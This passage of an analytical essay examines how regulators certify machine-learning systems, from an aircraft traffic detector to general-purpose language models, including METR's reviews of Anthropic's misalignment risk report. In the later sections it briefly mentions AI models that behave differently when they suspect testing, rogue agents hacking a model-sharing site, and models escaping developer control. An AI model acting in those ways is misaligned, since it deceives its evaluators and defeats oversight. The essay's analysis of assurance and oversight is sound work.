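3. Coverage measures show whether the tests have exercised the whole program.
4. The product in service is the one the engineers examined.

If these hold and a thorough review finds no mistakes, few mistakes probably remain. Machine learning weakens all four, some much more than others.

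### Applying the argument to a traffic detector

A company can write a requirement such as "detect 95 per cent of aircraft within three kilometres", and testers can check it. A conventional developer would then break it down into rules detailed enough to program, but nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that the intended behaviour emerges from training instead. The training pictures therefore take the place of many of the detailed requirements. If the people who labelled the pictures drew boxes round aeroplanes and helicopters but not round hot-air balloons, the network learns to ignore balloons, even though nobody decided that it should.

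Tracing fails for a related reason. Bas Gouverneur, chief executive of Daedalean, which makes an aircraft detector, told the American pilots' association AOPA (*Daedalean PilotEye*) that training adjusts millions of parameters, too many for a person to trace their effect on the output. If tests show that the network misses gliders, an engineer cannot isolate and repair the part that deals with gliders. The usual remedy is to add pictures of gliders and train again, which alters parameters throughout the network and may make it worse at finding helicopters.

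Coverage measures become almost meaningless for a neural network. The code that runs it mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and every picture passes through all of it, so a single test can run 100 per cent of the code. A picture of an empty sky would do this without showing whether the network can find aircraft. Measuring coverage by the combinations of units that are on or off for a given picture, as they are in many networks, is impractical because even 300 such units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros.

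The premise of a fixed product holds up best, because the maker can stop training, though every retraining produces a new product. Daedalean fixes its networks in the laboratory, according to AOPA, and the same picture then always gives the same result. This offers limited reassurance, because a camera in flight hardly ever takes exactly the same picture twice. The network may also behave differently after engineers move it from the powerful computers they trained it on to a small one in the aircraft, for example because they round its parameters to save memory.

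Mathematical proof can still help where the inputs have a clear meaning. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to prove several properties of prototype networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. These networks take in numbers such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the researchers could state exactly what the output should be when that aircraft is far away and slow. For a network that takes in pixels from a camera, somebody might prove that brightening a particular picture by 1 per cent never changes the result, but they would have to define a glider in pixels before they could prove that the network finds every glider.

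According to Rushby, conventional software standards work by making it unlikely that a program is imperfect at all. The traffic detector is certainly imperfect, because it misses some aircraft in tests. The safety case therefore depends entirely on measuring how often it fails.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Measuring a low failure rate directly takes a long time. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its probability of running for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with a rate of λ would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives T = ln 20 / λ, or about 3/λ hours.

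| Target rate per hour | Hours needed without a failure | One system running non-stop | 100 systems running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,400 years |

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA used similar arithmetic in 1993 to argue that testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. The table also assumes that the system never fails during the test; if it fails once, the time needed rises to about 4.7 divided by the target rate. In practice engineers would correct the fault, and strictly speaking the count would then start again, because the corrected system is a different one.

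Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write the same program and multiplying their failure rates. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two networks trained on similar pictures will probably also miss the same white glider in front of a white cloud.

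A high score on individual pictures can mislead in the same way. Suppose the detector misses an aircraft in 1 per cent of pictures and examines ten pictures a second. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the aircraft in all twenty pictures over two seconds would be one in 10⁴⁰. But consecutive pictures of the glider are nearly identical, so a network that misses it in one may well miss it in all of them.

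Simulation can produce more test hours cheaply, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator. If its programmers never thought of dead insects on the lens, a billion simulated hours will not show the failures these insects cause.

Testing becomes more practical when the company works out how reliable the detector must be as part of the whole system. Suppose the safety assessment allows the detector to miss an aircraft during a close encounter once in 100,000 flight hours, and close encounters happen once in 1,000 hours. The detector may then miss one encounter in 100. About 300 independent encounters without a miss would show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this limit, and test pilots could stage that many. The encounters would have to include gliders, low sun, haze and dark hillsides in realistic proportions. This calculation does not make testing practical for a detector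 that steers an airliner by itself, because each miss might cause a collision and the target is one in a billion.

### What 270 million driverless miles can show

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same formula to driverless cars in 2016. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the fleet's death rate were the same as that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles.

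Ten years later, Waymo has nearly covered the smaller distance. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November 2026. Injuries are common enough to make this result informative. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 208 reported injuries over the same distance. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the result depends on how fairly Waymo chose its human comparison.

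The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The national average implies about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely suggest that Waymo's rate is as low as human drivers'. Waymo's record includes fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a junction, including an empty Waymo, and a man died. The Waymo did not contribute to the crash, but the national rate counts every death regardless of fault. It also includes fast rural roads, where people die more often than on city streets.

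Waymo also kept changing its software, so the 270 million miles were not all driven by the same version. Suppose the current version had driven 10 million miles without a death. On that evidence alone, its death rate could be as high as 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human average. The older miles are still relevant if updates are small and Waymo tests each one well before release, but how much weight they deserve is a matter of judgement. They mainly support the claim that Waymo's process for building and updating cars has so far caused few injuries. An average can also hide particular weaknesses. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure.

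### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's response, learning assurance, is to look for mistakes in the data and the training as well as in the code. The aim is to show that the trained model performs well enough, works on new inputs (generalisation) and tolerates small disturbances such as noise (robustness). EASA regards its first joint report with Daedalean, from 2020, as the first major step in defining the process.

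Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from the system's requirements to the code, and the right side goes up from tests of small parts to tests of the whole. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and the training, so the drawing becomes a W. Cima and colleagues describe the steps, which for the traffic detector would be roughly these:

1. **System requirements:** engineers decide which aircraft the detector must find, at what distances and in what conditions.
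2. **Data management:** they collect and label pictures that match those requirements, then divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. **Learning process management:** before training starts, they choose the measures of performance, the types of network to try and the computers to use.
4. **Training:** they train candidate networks, compare them on the validation set and pick the best.
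5. **Learning process verification:** they run that one network on the test set, study its failures and pass them to the people assessing the system's safety.
6. **Implementation:** they convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. **Verification of the converted network:** they check its speed and memory use, and confirm that it is still accurate enough.
8. **Independent data and learning verification:** they check that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.
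9. **System verification:** they test the complete detector against the requirements from step 1.

The order prevents some easy ways of getting an impressive result. If the team chose among networks by their scores on the test set, the winner's score would partly reflect luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, gives an upper limit on the true error rate. For one network tested on *n* independent pictures, the limit at 95 per cent confidence is the measured error rate plus √(ln 20 / (2*n*)). If the network gets 2 per cent of 10,000 pictures wrong, the limit is 3.2 per cent. If the team tried 50 networks on the same pictures and kept the best, the limit for the same measured rate would rise to 3.9 per cent.

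In its guidance, EASA asks for measurable limits of this kind on how far performance may drop with new inputs. Any such limit applies only to pictures from the same mix of conditions as the test set. Ten thousand consecutive frames from one sunny afternoon are not independent of one another, and they provide very little evidence of how the system performs in fog.

Developers therefore have to define an operational design domain, the conditions under which the model must work as expected. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this domain also guides how data is selected and collected. The detector's domain might cover daylight, certain altitudes, a minimum visibility and a limited amount of dirt on the lens. A separate monitor can warn the pilot when the camera's pictures fall outside this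 domain.

Learning assurance thus partly replaces each premise of the conventional argument. The operational design domain and the data replace detailed requirements. Records of how the team collected the data and trained the model make it possible to trace a finished network back to its sources. Coverage of the domain replaces coverage of the code. Control over the training computers, the aircraft's computer and later changes keeps the product fixed. Coverage of the domain is probably the weakest replacement, because the team can check the data for a condition, such as dead insects, only if someone has thought of it.

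### EASA's levels and draft rules

EASA sorts AI systems by how much people hand over to them. The levels below follow a paper that EASA (2026) prepared for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, with versions of the traffic detector as examples:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information in the background, with no link to decisions | A program that counts aircraft in recorded flight video |
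| 1 | Helps a person who makes the decisions | A screen that marks other aircraft, or suggests a turn |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | A system that turns the aircraft unless the pilot overrules it |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention at the time | A pilotless air taxi that avoids traffic by itself |

A low level doesn't mean a low risk. A pilot who trusts an empty screen and stops looking out of the window could hit a glider even though the software made no decision. EASA therefore also considers how much harm a failure could do, much as it does for conventional software. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is keeping learned models out of levels A and B at first, and it doesn't treat a model more leniently because it is only one component of a larger system.

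EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The NPA responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. According to EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations in service and keep traceable records. Their training, validation and test data would have to be independent of one another and represent the conditions of use. Safety-related systems could not keep learning in operation, so a maker would have to retrain the model on the ground and go through a controlled change process. This is stricter than the AI Act's treatment of changes announced in advance.

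None of this is binding yet. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will connect the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA has handled individual projects through special conditions based on its concept papers, which set out what it is likely to require.

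The latest concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, adds Level 3, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Consultation on it ended in August. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises its opening chapters. EASA acknowledges there that nobody can check every behaviour of such a system, and aims instead to limit and manage the uncertainty.

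The same chapters propose giving credit for a "net safety benefit". A system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic. This is reasonable because withholding a detector also carries risk, since a pilot without one may hit a glider. But the benefit of a detector depends on how pilots use it. If they look outside less often once they have a screen, the maker would need to subtract the aircraft they no longer spot themselves.

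Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA did not expect to approve Level 2 automation, or Level 3 automation where a person can still intervene, before 2035. He gave 2050 as the earliest date for fully independent systems.

### What pilots and engineers should be able to understand

EASA uses "explainability" more broadly than IEEE 7001 does, to include information for experts. Its guidance describes two kinds of explainability. Development explainability helps engineers, certifiers and investigators understand why a model behaves as it does. Operational explainability must give users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, information at the right moment and in the right amount of detail.

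A pilot using the traffic detector might need only a box around the other aircraft, its distance and a warning when low sun blinds the camera, since the pilot can check the box by looking out of the window. Engineers would want much more, including every encounter the network missed, heatmaps of the pixels that influenced it and a record of the data used for each version. EASA also expects systems to record data in service for accident investigators and continuous safety checks.

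According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance calls for additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk when engineers cannot fully understand a neural network. Explainability is therefore one kind of evidence among several, and other measures can compensate when it is limited. This seems right for a detector that engineers can test in hundreds of staged encounters, but less so where a failure would be rare and catastrophic.

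### ED-324, the unfinished standard

Developers of conventional software in America and Europe follow the same standard, which regulators in both places accept. A joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been working on a similar standard for machine learning since 2019. SAE calls the document ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

The committee first published a statement of concerns, in April 2021, describing what was wrong with existing methods. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide deck from August 2025, reports that a ballot on the main document closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and that the committee planned to publish the document in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including worked examples, is due in June 2027.

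The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards, and only functions up to level C. It leaves out information security and human factors. The committee borrowed from learning assurance and the W-shaped process, and added a unit called a machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the software that prepares their inputs and outputs. Engineers can then treat the constituent as a single part of the aircraft and use the existing standards for everything around it.

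The standard's narrow scope makes it less useful to a company that wants to build a pilotless aircraft. But the scope does fit what testing can check, since level C is roughly where a maker could still collect enough test hours to see whether the process had worked.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" systems, which are fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt, and starts with the learned ones. When an applicant proposes something existing guidance does not cover, the agency and the applicant agree on the evidence in a document called an issue paper.

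In one early case, the avionics company Collins Aerospace wanted to use a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice. Collins described the network's intended use, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the regulations. The paper by Bezzecchi and colleagues has an author who works at Collins.

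This network was unusually easy to check because it replaced a conventional algorithm that did the same job but needed more computing power. Its developers could presumably run the old algorithm on as many flights as they liked and compare the answers, which amounts to having a complete specification. The traffic detector's developers depend on people to label the pictures, because no algorithm can supply the right answer for a picture of a cloud that may have a glider in front of it.

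The FAA also asks more about the finished model than about the process. In meetings with industry, it has listed characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and demonstrate, including the model's expected error and the confidence in that figure, the model's sensitivity to small changes in the input, and its behaviour inside and outside its operational design domain. For the traffic detector, an applicant might have to state how much a little haze reduces detection and what the screen shows when the aircraft flies into thick fog.

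### PilotEye, from 2021 to 2026

PilotEye is a real counterpart to the traffic detector. Daedalean developed it for light aircraft with the American avionics company Avidyne. It looks for hazards that do not broadcast their position, such as gliders, drones and birds. In December 2021 Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft. EASA was to review the product at the same time, according to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*.

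Daedalean planned to launch PilotEye in 2023. In June 2025, AIN (2025) reported that the regulators had completed two of four audits and that the companies expected level C certification by the end of the year. That autumn, AOPA reported the same count and said the third audit had been due to begin in the summer. In conventional software projects, the first two audits cover plans and development and the third examines verification results, so the most difficult evidence for a neural network was probably still to come.

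In August 2025 the drone maker Destinus announced that it would buy Daedalean. Vertical reported that the companies expected to close the deal by the end of the year. Destinus wants the technology for civil and military unmanned aircraft, so a detector for private pilots may have become less of a priority. By early December 2026, almost five years after the application, there appeared to be no announcement that either regulator had certified PilotEye.

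No other learned system appears to have been approved for a safety-critical job on a civil aircraft either. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun as the likely first case, followed by traffic detection. A certificate for a small modification can attract little attention, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that none has been issued. The FAA's agreement with Collins settles what evidence the company must supply but does not itself approve a product. Medical regulators, by contrast, have authorised learned systems for years.

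### Objections to learning assurance

The FAA's main objection to ED-324 is that it emphasises how developers build a model over how the finished model performs. Although the FAA itself has relied on development processes for conventional software for decades, the objection makes sense. A team could keep perfect records of its data and still produce a poor detector, and unlike most software, a detector has an error rate that testers can measure.

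SAE International and EUROCAE answer that their draft is based on performance, since the safety of a learned model depends on meeting thresholds and accepting a certain rate of error. They add that the requirements for performance and data quality are derived from those for the whole system. A better reply may be that evidence about process and evidence about performance depend on each other. A score on 10,000 test pictures means little unless the process kept those pictures out of the training set. The FAA's list of characteristics would fit naturally into the W-shaped process as what steps 5 and 7 must demonstrate.

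Other critics worry that learning assurance tells developers what to achieve but not how. Werner and colleagues note that EASA specifies neither tools nor processes for meeting its objectives. EASA has sponsored research on this through MLEAP, a project described in *The research objectives and expected outcome*, which looked for practical ways to assess whether data are complete and representative, and whether models generalise and are robust. DO-178C also leaves the choice of method to developers, but they can draw on decades of examples that regulators have accepted. The first company to argue that its pictures of gliders are representative has no such precedent to follow.

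The safety argument also depends on an adequate description of the conditions in which the system will operate. If the operational design domain omits something that matters, the data and tests will probably omit it too. The proposed safeguard, a monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs, can also fail. It may be a learned model that misses some of those inputs, and an image can look ordinary yet contain a glider that the network misses. Monitoring in service would eventually reveal some of these gaps, provided that somebody reports near misses with aircraft that the system did not display.

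The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Applied strictly, this would rule out practically every deep neural network, including detectors that might prevent collisions. EASA would accept systems that are not fully understood if they came with limits on use, extra safeguards and explanations suited to the user. This position is easier to defend for a device that adds to the pilot's own lookout than for one that replaces it. The association has a stronger argument when it asks that AI meet the same standards as any other system on board, and EASA says that the use of AI cannot lower the agency's expectations of safety.

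Finally, nobody yet knows whether learning assurance works. Conventional software standards have a very good safety record, and regulators hope to build a similar one for learning assurance by starting with functions that can do limited harm. EASA's concept paper would also let developers collect data in "shadow operations", where a system runs in real conditions. This is a sensible way to begin, but success at level C would transfer poorly to more dangerous functions. A fleet that flew 300,000 hours without a serious miss would support a failure rate of one in 100,000 per hour, but it would have to fly 10,000 times as long to support a rate of one in a billion.

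## Certifying general-purpose models that have no fixed use

Regulators can ask for evidence about a traffic detector because everyone agrees on what it is for. Aviation authorities start from a function and the worst effect of its failure, and medical regulators start from the intended use. Regulators have neither starting point for a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, because its developer trains it to respond to text on almost any subject and customers decide afterwards what to do with it.

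Suppose a company sells hospitals a language model only to summarise patients' notes for doctors, who can still open the originals. An assessor can list the ways a summary could harm a patient, such as omitting a drug allergy, and then run the model on 3,000 past sets of notes that mention one. If every summary includes the allergy, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the model omits it for fewer than about one in 1,000 similar sets of notes.

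Suppose the company offers the same model for any task. Hospital staff use it to summarise notes, where 0.1 per cent of its answers contain a serious mistake, to translate leaflets (2 per cent) and to work out children's doses (15 per cent). If 90 per cent of a hospital's requests are for summaries, 9 per cent for translations and 1 per cent for doses, 0.42 per cent of all answers will contain a serious mistake. If the shares are 50, 20 and 30 per cent, the figure rises to 4.95 per cent, nearly twelve times as high for the same model. The model therefore has no single overall error rate, because the rate depends on a mix of tasks that users choose and keep changing.

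Grading by severity fails for a similar reason. The same wrong number may be fatal in a prescription but harmless in a poem. A certifier who assumed the worst use would demand level A evidence for the whole model, which nobody can supply for a neural network. Assuming the most common use would mean demanding hardly any evidence.

A developer can also avoid having an intended use. EU medical device law determines a product's intended purpose from the manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising. A chatbot whose terms of use exclude diagnosis may therefore stay outside that law, even if thousands of people ask it to diagnose their rashes every day.

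The problem is harder for agents, which are models that act through software tools, such as email or a web browser, and choose their own steps towards a goal. An agent asked to organise a hospital's clinic for tomorrow might rebook patients, write to them or try to change a prescription. A list of permitted tools and data would give an assessor something like an operational design domain, provided the agent stays inside it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has warned that incidents like the hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents are likely to recur.

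### Certify each application

One proposal is to certify the products that people build with a general model, not the model itself. The AI Act does a version of this. A supermarket that used a general chatbot to rank job applicants would have created a high-risk system and would take on the duties of a provider.

This works well for the hospital summariser, whose users, conditions and mistakes an assessor can count. It works less well when the underlying model changes. If 500 medical products depend on one model, replacing it puts all 500 sets of test results in doubt at once. The product makers could insist on keeping the old version, but then they would miss any later fixes.

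A more serious gap is that some dangers don't come from any particular application. People who want a model's help writing malware won't apply to have that use certified. Developers also use their newest models internally, often before anyone outside the company has built a product with them.

### Certify the developer

An assessment of the developer can cover all its models, including unreleased ones. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's processes but not the behaviour of any model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tried something closer to a safety assessment of whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

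The main weakness of auditing a company's management is that careful companies still make mistakes. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous chemical and biological requests. Its staff had not noticed the gap earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic would probably still do well in such an audit, because it published 186 pages on its own risks. Aviation regulators require aircraft makers to have safety management systems, but they also examine each design.

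### Assess the model against listed dangers

Assessors can also start with a catastrophe and ask whether the model could contribute to it. This is the only one of these methods that doesn't require them to invent a use for a general-purpose model before testing it. To test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, they might give one group of volunteers the model and another only a search engine, then have experts compare the plans each group writes. If the model makes little difference, its developer can argue that this risk is low, whatever else people use the model for.

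It can't cover a danger missing from the list, and testers may miss a dangerous ability simply because they aren't skilful enough to find it. Tests also become less useful as models improve. According to the same blog post, by August 2026 Anthropic's models were reaching the top scores on its best task-based tests of automated research, so those tests could no longer show that an ability was absent. Test results are also weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested, since it may behave differently otherwise.

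Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it. Similarly, nobody could show how much meeting DO-178C's objectives improved safety, but the committee that wrote it at least agreed on what good software engineering looked like.

### What the EU requires

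The AI Act regulates general-purpose models through the developer's processes and a list of dangers. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also test the models, including by attacking them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

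The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into detailed commitments that companies can choose to sign. Under its safety chapter, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework and assesses at least four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, then reports to the Commission's AI Office on how the model compares with them. It must also use independent evaluators, unless it cannot find suitable ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

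The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities for these risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. An evaluator who could not get computer time for a test would therefore have grounds for complaint under the Code.

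None of this produces a product certificate. A general-purpose model does not carry a CE marking, no notified body examines it, and the AI Office does not have to approve it before release. Following the Code helps a provider demonstrate compliance but does not create the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard.

The Commission's strongest powers apply once a model is on the market. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Uuk reports that in November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed as a result. In an open letter to EU leaders, several civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power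 and test results. This seems right, because an authority that doubts a toymaker's declaration can buy the toy and test it, but it needs an AI company's help to find out how the company trained a model.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in the company's previous report.

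The misalignment section is laid out like a safety case, with eight main claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not discovered is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Each alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable to the extent that they are independent, as with the thrust reverser's controller and lock. But if Anthropic's tests cannot detect some kind of misalignment, they may have missed it in the earlier models too, and two of the four lines of evidence would fail together.

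METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report, and the reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it but removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

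Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The argument from limited capability weakens as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

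A certifier who found the evidence this weak would have had to refuse a certificate. Jurkovic and colleagues could find the evidence inadequate and still agree with the conclusion because Anthropic did not need their approval. METR had also found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026), and that finding had no legal effect either.

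METR's access has since improved. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that from 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, and gave up its veto over their risk analyses. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low. It added that those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which readers could not have established from the company's public report.

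Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted. Aircraft makers also keep their test results confidential, but a public authority that can refuse certification has read them.

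Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The revocable authority seems the more serious problem, since staff without such ties would still have to leave if Anthropic asked them to. But METR published unwelcome findings while Anthropic still held a veto, so the arrangement has some value as a source of information.

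### American proposals to block dangerous models

Three proposals from 2026 would give outside assessment more legal force in the United States. The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte, the Democrat Lori Trahan and four other representatives introduced on 23 July. It covers developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. According to BillTrack50, licensed "independent verification organizations" would continually assess the largest of these developers. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

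Daniel King, a supporter of the bill at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the verifiers would judge whether the developer's framework, if followed properly, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. They would not apply a technical standard to the model. Their review would go further than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, because they could reject the company's targets as too weak. Fathom, another supporter, adds that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. OpenAI has endorsed the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

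Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks within 72 hours. A developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

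In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access, and government power to block risky training. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, so that AI systems don't improve themselves faster than people can keep up. He opposes a general pause.

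| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Licensed verifiers | Registered evaluators, with no licence | Outside testers and auditors, and evaluators inside companies |
| Who can block | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court | The government |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides those on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides similar laws and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | States mostly free to go further |

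Amodei has argued that frontier models, like airplanes, should have to pass technical tests and audits. His outline is closer to aircraft certification than either bill is. An aircraft cannot enter service until its maker has shown that it is safe, while both bills would let a model stay in use until the government shows that it is dangerous. Jurkovic and colleagues' finding that the evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment would be a good reason to withhold a certificate, but it would be of little use to a Commerce Department that had to prove an imminent risk.

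### Objections to the proposals

Anthropic's support for AI regulation has led to accusations of "regulatory capture", in which an industry or its leading companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Amodei acknowledged these accusations in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Established developers can afford audits that might ruin a newcomer, and can steer a legislature towards rules that demand little. Writing about the same essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that the company calling for a slower race was winning it.

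The charge fits Anthropic's draft bill better than it fits the November essay. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Under the bill, a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm to the developer and the public from blocking it, but not the harm from leaving it in use. The essay's proposals would burden a leading developer more. As quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants federal law to be primarily a floor, and he does not want compliance with it to protect companies from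 lawsuits. Anthropic has also said it will rewrite the part of its bill that overrides state law.

The case for requiring a court hearing before a model is suspended is stronger than critics of the draft bill allow, because a minister who can suspend a model by order could use that power against a company that had displeased the government. Hashim thinks this fear explains much of the bill. Aviation handles the problem by letting the authority act at once and the company appeal afterwards. The same arrangement would suit AI models, since an imminent catastrophe may happen before a court can rule.

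Germer (2026) criticises the FRONTIER Act in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that oversight will begin too late unless developers keep records as events happen and truly independent people verify them. Cotra's objection also applies, because a licence can show that a verifier has no conflict of interest but not that it can measure a risk nobody yet knows how to measure. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

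## Institutional reasons for the delay, and whether certification of AI has been slow

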